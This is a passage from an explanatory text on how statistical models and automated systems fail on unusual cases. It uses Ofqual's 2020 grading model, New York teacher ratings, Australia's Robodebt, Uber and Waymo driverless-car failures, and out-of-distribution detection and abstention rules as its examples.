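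Rare failures are also harder to detect when a model handles few cases. Suppose a model fails once in 100,000 cases. A clinic that uses it for 50 patients a day would see a failure about every five and a half years, while a service that answers a billion questions a day would have 10,000 failures daily. The service would have enough failures to study, but the clinic's doctors may never see the same one twice, so they have little chance of noticing a pattern.

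Usually only the company that runs a service can study those failures, because it has the logs. Influence methods also require access to the model's weights and training data, and MAGIC requires access to the whole training process. An outside researcher who can only submit cases and read the answers has to rely on testing. Better access would make many failures easier to find, even if the model stayed just as complex.

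Testing still reveals less about a complex model than about a simple one. If an outsider knows that a secret formula is linear with 20 inputs, 21 well-chosen cases are enough to work out every coefficient and so predict the formula's answer for any other case. A large network can't be worked out from so few cases. It may, for example, contain a bend that affects only houses above 200 m², which tests on smaller houses would not detect.

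## What happens to unusual people when a formula grades, scores or bills them?

A formula can give accurate results for most people and seriously wrong ones for those who don't fit its assumptions. This happened with school-leaving grades in England in 2020, a teacher's rating in New York in 2014 and benefit debts in Australia between 2015 and 2019. None of these systems was a neural network. Official reports and court documents describe how they worked, so we can trace many of the wrong results to a particular step in the calculation.

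### Grades from a school's past results

In March 2020, the British government cancelled that summer's exams because of the coronavirus pandemic. Students still needed grades because universities select applicants largely by their A-levels, the exams that many students in England take at 18. The government directed Ofqual, England's exams regulator, to arrange the grades and keep their national spread similar to that of earlier years. For each subject, schools submitted a ranking of their students from strongest to weakest and the grade that teachers thought each student would most likely have achieved.

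For larger classes, the model used the ranking and ignored the teachers' grades. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) sets out the calculation. It starts with the share of the school's students who reached each grade in the subject over the previous three years. It then adjusts that share if this year's students did better or worse than their predecessors in their GCSEs, the exams that students take at 16:

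predicted share = past share + r × (q − p)

Here q is the share of this year's students who would reach the grade if they did as well as students nationally with similar GCSE results, and p is the same figure for the school's past students. The number r shrinks the adjustment when some students have no GCSE record.

In Ofqual's example, 6.7% of a school's past students had earned an A*, the top grade. This year's students had slightly better GCSE results, so q (6.5%) was higher than p (5.2%). With r at 0.89, the predicted share rose to 7.9%, or 2.8 students in a class of 35, and the top three students in the ranking provisionally received an A*. A final step adjusted grade boundaries across the country to keep national results in line with predictions.

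### Why a strong student could miss the top grade

A student's own GCSE results affected the calculation only through the figures for the whole class. Suppose nobody at a school has earned an A* in a subject for three years, and this year's class of 20 resembles the earlier ones except for one outstanding student. In the subject Ofqual used as its example, 36.1% of students in the top tenth by GCSE results earned an A*, compared with 0.5% in the fifth tenth. Replacing one student from the fifth tenth with one from the top tenth therefore raises q by 35.6/20, or about 1.8 percentage points.

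With complete GCSE records, the predicted share of A*s is then 1.8%, or 0.36 of a student. That rounds to zero, so the outstanding student gets an A at best, however certain the teachers are. If the school's students have rarely earned As either, the grade could be lower still. Two such students would raise the prediction to 0.71 of a student, which rounds up to one A*. It would go to whichever of them the teachers had ranked higher.

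Shortly before results day, the chair of the House of Commons Education Committee warned that standardised grades could be unfair to unusual students. The PoliticsHome article *The unconscious bias of standardised grades* gave the example of a student with three predicted A*s whose school had never had a result above a C.

The same mechanism could harm students at the bottom of a class. If a school usually had a few failures, the model would predict some that year and assign them to the lowest-ranked students, even if nobody in the class deserved to fail. Ofqual's *Standardisation of grades in general qualifications in summer 2020*, a later study of outliers, illustrates this with a class in which teachers give the two weakest students Cs, but the model gives one an E and leaves the other ungraded.

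In both examples, the school's past results are correct, and the model fails because this year's students are unusual for the school. But an unusual year in a school's past could also lower the grades of ordinary students. For example, a flood that lowered results in 2019 could also lower grades in 2020 unless the school appealed. FE Week's *Exams 2020 Ofqual confirms final appeals process for GCSEs and A levels* reported that a school could appeal if its earlier students were not representative of this year's, for instance after a fire or flood.

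### An exception for small classes

Ofqual accepted that no statistical model can reliably predict grades for very small groups. It measured a group's size by the harmonic mean of the number of students that year and the number of past results, which stays fairly low if either number is low. Students in groups with a mean below 5 received their teachers' grades. The model set the spread of grades for groups above 15, and Ofqual blended the two methods for groups between 5 and 15.

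For example, a class of 8 with 24 past results has a harmonic mean of 12, which gives the teachers' grades a weight of 30%. A class of 20 with 60 past results has a harmonic mean of 30, so the teachers' grades have no weight. An outstanding student's chance of an A* could therefore depend on how many classmates took the same subject.

Teachers' grades were generally higher than the model's, so small classes did better. In Latin, the share of A*s was 19.2 percentage points above the national prediction, compared with 0.2 points in psychology, which has much larger classes. The share of grades at A or above rose by 4.7 points from 2019 at private schools, but by only 0.3 points at sixth-form and further-education colleges. Ofqual could have offset the generous grades in small classes by lowering grades in large ones. It decided not to, because that would have penalised students in large classes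 for a problem they had not caused.

### Why Ofqual withdrew the results

Students received their results on 13 August 2020. The model had set 39.1% of the 718,276 A-level grades, or about 281,000, below the teachers' grades. It left 58.7% unchanged and raised 2.2%. Most reductions were by one grade, but 3.5% of all grades fell by two or more.

Ofqual had tested the model on data from 2019. After leaving out schools with fewer than ten students in a subject, it found that the predictions were within one grade for more than 90% of students in 51 of 55 subjects. Ofqual assumed in this test that schools would rank their students correctly, and it counted a one-grade error as a success, although a student can lose a university place over one grade.

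Roger Taylor, then Ofqual's chair, later described the system's collapse to MPs. According to the House of Commons Education Committee's transcript, *The Impact of Covid-19 on education and children’s services* (2020), the government announced just before results day that students could appeal using their mock exam marks. Ofqual published rules for these appeals on 15 August and took them down the same night after the education secretary objected. Taylor said it was starting to look as if 85% to 90% of students would end up with their teachers' grades, while a few would miss out because they could not appeal this way. On 17 August, Ofqual replaced each result with the higher of the teachers' grade and the calculated grade, according to its *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020).

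Taylor told the MPs that the fundamental mistake was to believe the public would ever accept such grades. He gave the example of 1,000 students who each have an 80% chance of an A. All of them could reasonably consider themselves A-grade students, but in a normal year about 200 would have a bad day and get a B. Here, the Bs had to be assigned using the model and the rankings, before anyone had sat an exam.

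This explains much of the anger, but it doesn't excuse the treatment of the outstanding student at a weak school. That student was not just unlucky, because the calculation gave almost no weight to the evidence that they were exceptional. *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence*, a review by the UK's Office for Statistics Regulation, praised the integrity of the people who built the models and stressed how hard their task was. It also found that they had mostly checked the results in aggregate, with little human review of individual grades before results day, and judged that the concerns about large differences from teachers' grades were predictable.

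### Why the unusual students were hard to find

Before it released the results, Ofqual searched for students near the top of their class whose GCSE results or teachers' grades were far above their classmates', and whose grades the model had lowered. It flagged 0.4% of entries by GCSE results and 0.3% by teachers' grades. If those shares apply to all A-level grades, they amount to roughly 2,900 and 2,200 grades.

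Ofqual couldn't tell which of these students had received the wrong grade. In one class of 20, the teachers' grades were almost the same as the model's on average, but the model had lowered the top student from an A* to an A. Ofqual thought the student had probably lost out. In a class of 37, the model had lowered the top student from an A* to a C, but the teachers' grades were on average 1.19 grades higher than the model's. Some reduction seemed justified, but nobody could say how much. Ofqual saw signs of unfair treatment in four of the 14 cases it published.

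Unusual GCSE results alone were a poor guide. Among students whose GCSE results differed greatly from their classmates', 64% kept the teachers' grade, compared with 59% of all students. The search could also miss students whose teachers had underestimated them, because their calculated grades would match the teachers' grades.

A researcher can report an outlier and leave it out of the calculation, but Ofqual had to give every student a grade. It decided that an automatic correction for outliers would help some students who didn't need it and miss others who did, so it left these cases to appeals.

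### A teacher's score falls from 14 to 1

New York State rated teachers partly by how much their pupils' test results improved. It used a value-added model, a kind of regression that predicts each pupil's score from the results of similar pupils across the state. The differences between actual and predicted scores determined the teacher's "growth score" out of 20.

Sheri Lederman taught fourth grade (children aged about nine) on Long Island. According to the court's decision in *Matter of Lederman v King* (McDonough, 2016), she received 14 points and a rating of "Effective" for the 2012–13 school year. The next year she received 1 point and a rating of "Ineffective", and the year after that she was rated "Effective" again.

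The pupils' results had changed much less than the score. In the first year, 68.75% met the state standard in English and 68.75% in maths. In the second, 61.1% met it in English and 72.2% in maths, compared with a state average of 31%. The state replied that these figures measure achievement, while the model measures growth. That distinction is valid, because pupils who start with high scores can meet the standard even if they learn little during the year.

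However, pupils with high scores also have little room to improve. One pupil scored 394 in third-grade maths, which was in the top percentile. The model predicted 399 for fourth grade, but the pupil scored 377, with 64 questions right and two wrong. This pupil's result gave Lederman a growth score of 27 out of 100. A perfect paper would have added only two correct answers, so the test could hardly show how much the pupil had learned that year.

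It is less clear that the model penalised teachers of strong pupils in general. An economist whose employer had developed the model picked the 100 teachers whose pupils' average past scores were closest to those of Lederman's pupils. The table compares their ratings with the fixed share of teachers that, according to one of Lederman's expert witnesses, the state assigned to each rating every year.

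| Rating | Fixed share of all teachers | 100 teachers with similar pupils |
|---|---|---|
| Highly effective | 7% | 5 |
| Effective | 77% | 80 |
| Developing | 9% | 12 |
| Ineffective | 7% | 3 |

If the model had treated such teachers very harshly, more than three of them should have been in the lowest category. Judge Roger McDonough found that the comparison was not detailed enough to assess. It also matched classes by average score, so it may not have isolated those with many pupils at the very top of the scale. The comparison still weakens the claim of a general bias.

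The evidence that the scores were unstable is stronger. A school principal testified that about a third of teachers moved by a whole rating category from one year to the next. In the Scarsdale district, the share of teachers rated "Ineffective" rose from zero to 19% in a year. Other experts told the court they knew of no published research showing that single-year scores were reliable.

Small classes help explain the instability. Suppose all teachers are equally good, and each pupil's growth is equally likely to fall anywhere from the 1st to the 100th percentile. In a class of 20, the average will usually fall between about 37 and 63 by luck alone. If a fixed 7% of teachers must receive the lowest rating, 7% of these teachers will get it even though they are all equally good.

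By the state's count, 26 of Lederman's 32 pupils did less well than similar pupils elsewhere, so one or two outliers don't explain the low score. A median or another robust average would probably have been low too. *L.I. teacher's lawsuit on evaluation rating is microcosm of issues* (2015), a report by the state's school boards association (NYSSBA), says the state's lawyer said the pupils had done worse than 98% of similar students. Limited room at the top of the scale, weaker teaching that year or a disrupted test day could each affect most of a class, and the score doesn't show which of them did.

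McDonough ruled in May 2016 that the score and rating were "arbitrary and capricious", the legal term for an official decision without a sound basis in reason or fact. The judge cited the evidence of bias at both ends of the scale, the small class, the limited room for strong pupils to show growth, and the score's unexplained fall from 14 to 1. McDonough found it most telling that the state fixed the share of teachers in each category in advance, regardless of pupils' results.

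The ruling cancelled only Lederman's score and rating for that year. McDonough declined to rule on the model as a whole because the state had already changed its rules. Growth scores could not affect teachers' employment until after the 2018–19 school year, teachers could appeal them, and the state planned a new model.

### Annual income and fortnightly benefits

Australia's Robodebt scheme used averaging rather than regression or any other model learned from data. Unemployment benefit there depends on how much a person earns each fortnight. The scheme compared past benefit payments with income records from the tax office, which often covered a whole year. If a person didn't supply payslips or other details to explain a difference, the system spread the recorded income evenly over the fortnights and demanded repayment of any benefit beyond what a person with that average income was entitled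 to.

Suppose a simplified benefit pays $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar a person earns above $100. A worker earns $1,600 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the year, then loses the job and earns nothing for the next 13. The worker reports this and correctly receives $500 in each of those fortnights.

The worker's annual income of $20,800 averages $800 over 26 fortnights. Someone who really earned $800 in a fortnight would be entitled to 500 − 0.5 × 700 = $150. The system calculates that the worker was overpaid $350 in each of the 13 fortnights out of work and bills them $4,550, although they owe nothing.

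The same calculation gives the right answer for someone who earned a steady $800 a fortnight all year. The income record is correct in both cases, so cleaning the data would not have helped. The rule assumed steady earnings, which is a poor assumption for people on unemployment benefit because many of them move in and out of work or have casual jobs. Irregular earnings may be unusual in the whole workforce, but they were common among the people the scheme billed.

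In November 2019, the Australian government accepted in a court case that averaged income alone could not establish a debt. When the Federal Court approved a settlement for Robodebt's victims in 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy said the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million of this from 381,000 of them, an average of nearly A$2,000 each. A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" in its 2023 report.

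### Consistency and individual accuracy

Supporters of formulas argue that human judgement is also unreliable and often less consistent, and the A-level results support them on this point. The table shows the cumulative share of grades in England from the 2019 exams, teachers in 2020 and the model.

| Source of grades | A* | A or above | B or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exams, 2019 | 7.7% | 25.2% | 51.1% |
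| Teachers, 2020 | 13.9% | 37.7% | 64.9% |
| Model, 2020 | 8.9% | 27.6% | 53.8% |

Using the teachers' grades would have nearly doubled the share of A*s in a year. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had generally predicted how students would do on a good day. This is reasonable for each student, but in any exam some students have a bad day.

Ofqual's outlier study reproduces an earlier comparison of 60,824 teacher estimates with the A-level grades students later achieved. About 49% of the estimates were exactly right, 36% were too high and 15% were too low. Ofqual could not have corrected the grades with a single national adjustment, because some schools were more generous than others. Two equally good students could receive different grades because one had stricter teachers. Ofqual intended the model to remove that difference.

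The effect on poorer students is harder to judge. The committee's chair quoted government figures showing that the share of grades at C and above was lower under the model than under the teachers' grades, by 10.42 percentage points for students from poorer backgrounds and 8.34 points for those from richer ones. Taylor replied that strong candidates from disadvantaged communities did better relative to others under the model than they would have under the teachers' grades alone. Taylor also said that the model had reduced the advantage of private schools, despite the exception for small classes. Ofqual's *Grading gaps in summer 2020* later found that large differences between teachers' and calculated grades were not substantially more likely for particular groups of students.

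These comparisons are about groups, though, and a model can keep every group's average steady while giving an outstanding student the wrong grade. Steady averages also preserve any inequality in earlier results. The statistics watchdog noted that schools' past grades include differences between groups and that there was little public discussion of this before the results came out.

Giving students the higher of the two grades protected those whom the model had underestimated, but it brought back much of the inconsistency between schools, because students with generous teachers benefited more than those with strict ones. Taylor told MPs that the episode had also disrupted universities and the following year's candidates.

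Once the government had cancelled the A-level exams, nobody could know what each student would have achieved, so some trade-off between consistency and individual accuracy was unavoidable. New York could have reduced the problem by averaging several years of a teacher's scores, as one of Lederman's expert witnesses recommended, although new teachers would have waited longer for a rating. The Australian government had much less excuse for Robodebt. Payslips and employers' records could often show what a person had earned in each fortnight, so it could have applied the same rule to everyone and calculated far more debts correctly. That would have taken more staff time, and the government left people on low incomes to find old payslips and prove that they owed nothing.

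## How do driverless cars handle situations they have rarely seen?

A driverless car may have only a few seconds to respond to an unusual situation. Most divide the driving task among several parts. Perception software uses cameras, radar and laser sensors to detect and classify objects. Prediction software estimates where those objects will go, and planning software chooses the car's speed and path. Maps add information that the sensors can't supply, such as the layout of lanes around the next bend.

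Developers often use neural networks for perception and prediction, but any part of the driving software can also contain hand-written rules. A mistake in an unusual situation therefore does not prove that a network failed.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The table combines the findings of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) with details from WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*. The distances assume the car stayed at its approach speed of 45 mph.

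| Seconds before impact | Distance | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 110 m | The system detected Herzberg |
| 5.6 to 1.2 | 110 to 24 m | The system could not settle on whether she was a pedestrian, a vehicle or a bicycle |
| 1.2 | 24 m | The system classified her as a bicycle moving into the car's path |
| About 1 | 20 m | The human operator looked back at the road |
| 0.02 | Less than 0.5 m | The operator began to steer left |

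A car braking hard from 45 mph on a dry road needs roughly 30 metres to stop. The system therefore detected Herzberg early enough to stop, but did not identify the danger in time.

Classification matters because a driving system usually predicts an object's movement partly from its type. A cyclist in the next lane will probably continue along it, while a person on foot may cross. Someone pushing a bicycle across a dark road is a corner case. The system failed partly at recognition, but its design also "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", according to the investigators' documents. If the designers did not account for such people, training the system on more photographs of pedestrians might not have prevented the crash.

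Two decisions about braking made the error more dangerous. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking without fully replacing them. Uber also designed its own system not to brake in an emergency once a crash had become unavoidable, even though braking would have reduced the force of the impact. The system relied on the operator to step in.

The operator was looking down towards a mobile phone. The NTSB named this distraction the probable cause of the crash, and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or lessen the impact. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising operators weakly and failing to address automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. The other factors it cited were Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and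 Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

Everyone involved expected a system under development to make mistakes. The NTSB concluded that the danger to the public therefore depended on the safeguards around the system.

### Waymo and closed freeway lanes

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, carries passengers in driverless cars. In 2026 its cars repeatedly drove into freeway lanes that road crews had closed.

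Waymo described the first incidents in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. One car drove past ramp closure signs into a construction zone in Phoenix on 11 April, and five more did so on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its handling of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, and on 8 June it decided to issue a recall.

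The recall covered 3,871 vehicles, but none had to go to a garage, because Waymo owns the cars and could update their software. It began the update on 16 June, resumed freeway driving on 25 June and finished the update on 29 June. The new software was supposed to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority than other hazards and slow the car when it might be inside one.

The problem returned in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes recall documents that list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 on 5 November. Another tried to pass California Highway Patrol cars on Interstate 280 during a "traffic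 break".

In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan describes traffic breaks, in which police cars with their lights on weave slowly across all the lanes to hold back the vehicles behind them. This gives crews time to remove debris or deal with an accident ahead. Hogan had never heard of traffic breaks before moving to California, but stayed behind the police when first encountering one. A driver can work out what to do without knowing the name of the manoeuvre, because a police car blocking the road is a strong hint not to overtake.

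California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the DMV cited "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones" despite earlier corrective action. Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets too.

On 19 November, Waymo filed two more recalls. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a Reuters story, says the first concerned closed freeway lanes and had no remedy yet. The second concerned intersections where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision involving a Waymo that had obeyed an officer's directions before something briefly obstructed the officer. Waymo had finished updating the software for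 this problem on 6 November.

The November recalls each covered 4,488 vehicles, 617 more than the June recall. The June recall covered only cars that had Waymo's fifth-generation driving system and could use freeways without a driver. The November recalls also covered cars with the sixth-generation system, and apparently included the entire fleet.

### Perception, planning or maps?

According to the June filing, the cars may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The first is a perception fault and the second a planning fault, since a car could detect the cones correctly and still drive between them to avoid another hazard. Waymo also changed how it identifies planned closures in advance, which suggests that better information about the road could have prevented some incidents even without changes to the driving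 software.

Other Waymo recalls show that a car can detect an unusual situation and still respond badly.

| Recall | What the cars did | Likely location of the fault |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025, school buses | Stopped for a bus, then set off too early | Prediction and planning |
| May 2026, floods | Slowed for a flooded lane but did not stop | Planning |
| June 2026, construction zones | Drove into closed freeway lanes | Perception, planning or both |
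| November 2026, closed lanes | Entered closed freeway lanes and kept driving | Not yet clear |
| November 2026, police directing traffic | Did not stay stopped for hand signals | Not yet clear |

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that a Waymo car might slow but not stop "in response to detecting a potentially untraversable flooded lane". Because this failure occurs after the car detects the flooding, training it on more photographs of floods would not necessarily correct the problem. As an interim remedy, Waymo restricted driving in bad weather and updated its maps.

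The collision at the police-controlled intersection could have happened because the system stopped following the officer's instruction once it could no longer detect the officer. That would be a fault of memory rather than recognition, but Waymo has not published enough detail to confirm it. None of these filings identifies a neural network as the faulty part. They show that the cars handled rare situations badly, but not how much of the problem came from gaps in the training data.

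### Fewer crashes, despite the recalls

Waymo analysed about 271 million driverless miles in five areas up to June 2026. It found 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. For the most serious injuries the reduction was 95%, or 55 crashes, which implies that Waymo's cars had about three such crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. The comparison counts crashes regardless of who caused them. According to Quartz (2026), the research behind an earlier version of these figures has passed peer review.

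This record is compatible with the recalls because the closed-lane incidents in the autumn caused no collisions and so would not add to a count of crashes. Such incidents are also rare. Waymo drove roughly 50 million miles between April and June, and the June recall lists 13 incidents in that period, or about one for every four million miles. Waymo (2026) equates 220 million miles with more than 250 lifetimes of human driving, which makes four million miles more than four lifetimes. The rate per freeway mile must be higher, because Waymo also drives extensively on city streets in most of these areas.

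Overall crash figures mostly reflect ordinary driving. Suppose a driverless car has 90% fewer crashes than a human driver in normal traffic, but ten times as many in rare situations that account for one in a thousand human crashes. For every 1,000 crashes that human drivers would have had, the car has about 100 in normal traffic and 10 in the rare situations, which is still 89% fewer overall.

The crash record also provides little evidence about freeways. In a version of the analysis covering miles up to December 2025, Waymo compares its cars with human benchmarks for surface streets, which exclude freeways. A low crash rate at city intersections doesn't show that a car can safely pass a construction crew at freeway speed. The lower crash rate also mostly benefits passengers and other people in everyday traffic, while a car in a closed lane endangers the people working there. The DMV had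 reason to act before a worker was hurt, even if Waymo's cars were safer on average.

Given Waymo's safety record, replacing its cars with human drivers because of these faults would probably have led to more injuries on city streets. Restricting the cars only on freeways kept most of the safety benefit while Waymo worked on a remedy.

### One fault in thousands of cars

If one human driver misreads a set of cones, others may still read them correctly, but cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake, as seven Waymos did in the Bay Area on 18 May.

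Suppose 100 cars pass a confusing lane closure. If each has a human driver with an independent 1% chance of entering it, we would expect about one mistake, and more than four would be very unusual. If all 100 instead share software with a 1% chance of containing a fault that would send them all into the closure, the expected number of mistakes is still one, but there is a 99% chance of none and a 1% chance of 100. A road crew might cope far more easily with one stray car than with 100.

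The school bus recall is the best-documented example of a shared fault. Waymo's cars already had a feature to stop them blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method of predicting other road users' intentions. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that the new predictions sometimes indicated that a Waymo car waiting behind a school bus was blocking the bus. The car then drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out, when children might be crossing.

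The feature and the aim of the new prediction method were each reasonable, but together they produced dangerous behaviour. The fault affected all 3,067 driverless vehicles running the software. Because the new version introduced the fault, the miles these vehicles had driven safely on earlier versions gave no protection against it. A crash record built up over several years is therefore weaker evidence about the latest software than its total mileage suggests.

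Shared software also makes faults faster to correct. Waymo updated all the vehicles in the June recall within two weeks, whereas thousands of human drivers would have to learn the lesson separately. But if the fix is incomplete, every car still has the fault.

### Searching for rare situations

Developers look for rare situations in three main places: recordings of real drives, computer simulations and staged tests.

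Driverless cars record what their sensors detect and how the software responds. Engineers can search these logs for sudden braking, requests for human help or particular objects such as cones and police cars. They use what they find to train the software and to test later versions. A large fleet has a considerable advantage because it encounters rare situations more often. If a situation arises once in ten million miles, Waymo's fleet, at roughly 17 million miles a month, would encounter it once or twice a month, while a person would have less than a one in ten chance of encountering it in a lifetime of driving.

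Log searches work best when something in the recording indicates trouble. If a car fails to recognise a closed ramp and drives through smoothly, a search for hard braking won't find the mistake. Engineers could instead compare the car's route with road agencies' lists of planned closures, but this would miss unlisted closures. A search also finds only what has already happened. Waymo's monitoring caught an early school bus incident on 22 September 2025, about a week after the company deployed the software widely.

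Simulation lets engineers test dangerous situations before they occur on the road. They can start from a recorded drive and change the spacing of the cones, the light, the traffic or the position of a police officer. Ten such features with five settings each give nearly ten million combinations, so engineers have to choose which to run. They may also miss situations they don't think of, such as an officer disappearing behind a truck halfway through giving directions.

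The simulated world can also be wrong. If the simulator replays a recording, the other cars follow their original paths even when the simulated Waymo does something new. A more realistic simulator makes the other cars react, but it needs a model of how people behave. That model may be least accurate in the unusual situations that engineers most want to test.

Staged tests avoid some of these problems by using real cars, cones and people on a closed course. Paoletto reports that when Waymo expands to a new place, it uses such tests, followed by phased testing on public roads. Staged tests are slow, so they cover far fewer variations than a simulator. By the rule of three, even 300 passes in a row would rule out only failure rates above about 1%. The participants also follow a script, which makes it hard to reproduce the improvised gestures and informal cooperation of real traffic.

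Passing these checks does not guarantee that a correction will work. Waymo deployed its school bus update in November 2025 after what it described in a filing as "successful validation". A year later, NHTSA began investigating whether the update had failed, because Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses. Most of the violations under investigation happened after Waymo said it had deployed the update, according to Claims Journal.

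## What can catch an unusual case before a decision is made?

An organisation can prevent harm from a model's mistake by noticing that a case is unusual, holding back the automatic decision and passing the case to someone who can judge it properly. Software can help with the first two steps, and European law gives people some rights to human judgement. These safeguards are weakest when a model is wrong but its output doesn't indicate uncertainty, which can easily happen with an outlier.

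### Scoring how familiar a case looks

A detector gives each new case a familiarity score and flags it if the score is below a threshold. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) describes several scores for networks that sort cases into classes. Some use the network's confidence, and others measure the case's distance from the training data.

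The simplest confidence-based score is the percentage the network gives to its top class. This misses cases far from the training data for which the network is almost certain of its answer. The energy score instead uses the raw class scores from which the network calculates its percentages. With the sign chosen so that familiar cases score high, it is

log(e^s₁ + e^s₂ + … + e^sₖ)

where s₁ to sₖ are the raw scores for the k classes. Suppose a typical training photograph has raw scores of 12, 7 and 7, and a strange one has 2, −3 and −3. The network is 98.7% confident in both, because the percentages depend only on the gaps between scores. The energy score is 12.0 for the typical photograph and 2.0 for the strange one, so a detector could flag the strange one. It would still miss a distant case whose raw scores are large.

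The best-known distance-based score is the Mahalanobis distance, D, which takes account of how features vary together:

D² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Here z is the list of the case's features, μ is the average for a class, and Σ is a table of how much each feature varies and how closely it follows the others. The detector calculates D for every class and keeps the smallest.

Suppose floor area and number of bathrooms have a correlation of 0.9. A house two standard deviations above average on both has a Mahalanobis distance D of 2.1. A house two standard deviations below average in area and two above in bathrooms has a distance of 8.9, although each value is still only two standard deviations from its average. In linear regression, a record's leverage is 1/n + D²/(n − 1) when D is computed from the mean and covariance of the inputs of all n records, so checking a new case's distance is close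 to checking its leverage.

For a network, D usually measures distance between internal features, so the detector can miss an oddity that those features don't represent. A detector can instead estimate how probable a case is under a model of the training data, but Salehi and colleagues report that some such models give unfamiliar images higher probabilities than familiar ones.

### Easy and hard tests for detectors

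Researchers test detectors on "far" cases, which look very different from the training data, and "near" cases, which resemble it. For a network trained on ten kinds of animals and vehicles, handwritten digits are far and photographs of other everyday objects are near. The table shows results from *BootOOD* (2025) for four established detectors on such a network. The AUC measures how well each detector separates unfamiliar images from familiar ones, and a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

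| Detector | AUC, near cases | AUC, far cases |
|---|---|---|
| KLM: compares the class percentages with a typical pattern for each class | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| DICE: energy score using only the most important weights | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| RankFeat: energy score after removing the strongest pattern in the features | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| MDSEns: Mahalanobis distance in several layers | 0.60 | 0.74 |

Stronger detectors exist, but three of these four did worse on near cases, as is usual. Near cases also matter more in practice, because a hospital is unlikely to send its X-ray software a photograph of a cat but will send it X-rays of patients with unusual anatomy.

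The best detector for one kind of case may be a poor choice for another. *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Plankton Recognition* (2025) found that the Residual method was excellent on far cases but limited on near ones, while the energy score and DICE were better on near cases but not always as effective on far ones.

Some published results on near cases may also be misleading. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) points out that a benchmark can label a class "unfamiliar" even though the network trained on it. The detector's score then partly reflects this contamination, not just its ability to recognise new cases.

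A useful detector must also avoid too many false alarms. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025), which tests detectors on software that locates objects in images, sets each threshold so that 95% of familiar cases pass. Suppose a detector with this threshold catches 80% of unfamiliar cases, and one case in 1,000 is unfamiliar. Among 100,000 cases, it flags 80 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and about 5,000 familiar ones. Fewer than 2% of the flagged cases are unfamiliar, so staff who check them may soon stop looking closely.

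### When should a model refuse to decide?

A model can abstain, which means passing a case to a person instead of deciding it. C. K. Chow worked out the basic rule in the 1950s for machines that read printed characters. If p is the probability that the model is wrong, the model should abstain when

p × cost of an error > cost of referral

The cost of referral includes the reviewer's time and mistakes. Suppose a wrong decision about a benefit claim costs $2,000, a review costs $50, and reviewers get 5% of cases wrong. A referral then costs $50 + 0.05 × $2,000 = $150 on average, so the model should refer any case where its chance of error is above $150 / $2,000 = 7.5%. The table applies this to 1,000 claims.

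| Claims | Chance that the model is wrong | Expected cost if the model decides | Expected cost if a reviewer decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 1% | $18,000 | $135,000 |
| 80 | 10% | $16,000 | $12,000 |
| 20 | 40% | $16,000 | $3,000 |

If the model decides every claim, the total cost is $50,000. If it refers the last two groups to reviewers, who then see only a tenth of the claims, the total falls to $33,000.

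The rule works only if the model's estimate of p is accurate. Suppose ten of the 900 apparently easy claims are outliers with a 50% chance of error, but the model estimates 1%. Each has an expected cost of $1,000, but the model calculates $20. Because $20 is less than the cost of referral, the model decides all ten.

The result also depends on whose costs the agency counts. A referral costs the agency $60, so if it counts only the $200 it spends correcting a wrong decision after an appeal, the threshold rises to 30%. The 80 claims with a 10% chance of error then no longer go to a reviewer, and the claimants bear most of the cost of the extra mistakes. Australia's Robodebt scheme shifted even more of the burden onto people by leaving them to find the payslips that could disprove its calculations.

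An organisation can also decide which cases to refer based on how much relevant data the model has, rather than on the model's confidence. England's exams regulator did this in 2020 by using teachers' grades for very small classes, but this didn't help outstanding students in large ones.

A driverless car may not have time for referral. Its immediate alternative to driving on is usually to slow down or stop, and stopping in a freeway lane can cause a crash.

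### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, replaces a single answer with a range or a set of possible answers. It guarantees how often the range will contain the truth, even if the underlying model is poor. For house prices, the simplest version works as follows:

1. Train a model on one set of records.
2. Use it to predict the prices of n other houses, called the calibration records, and note the size of each error.
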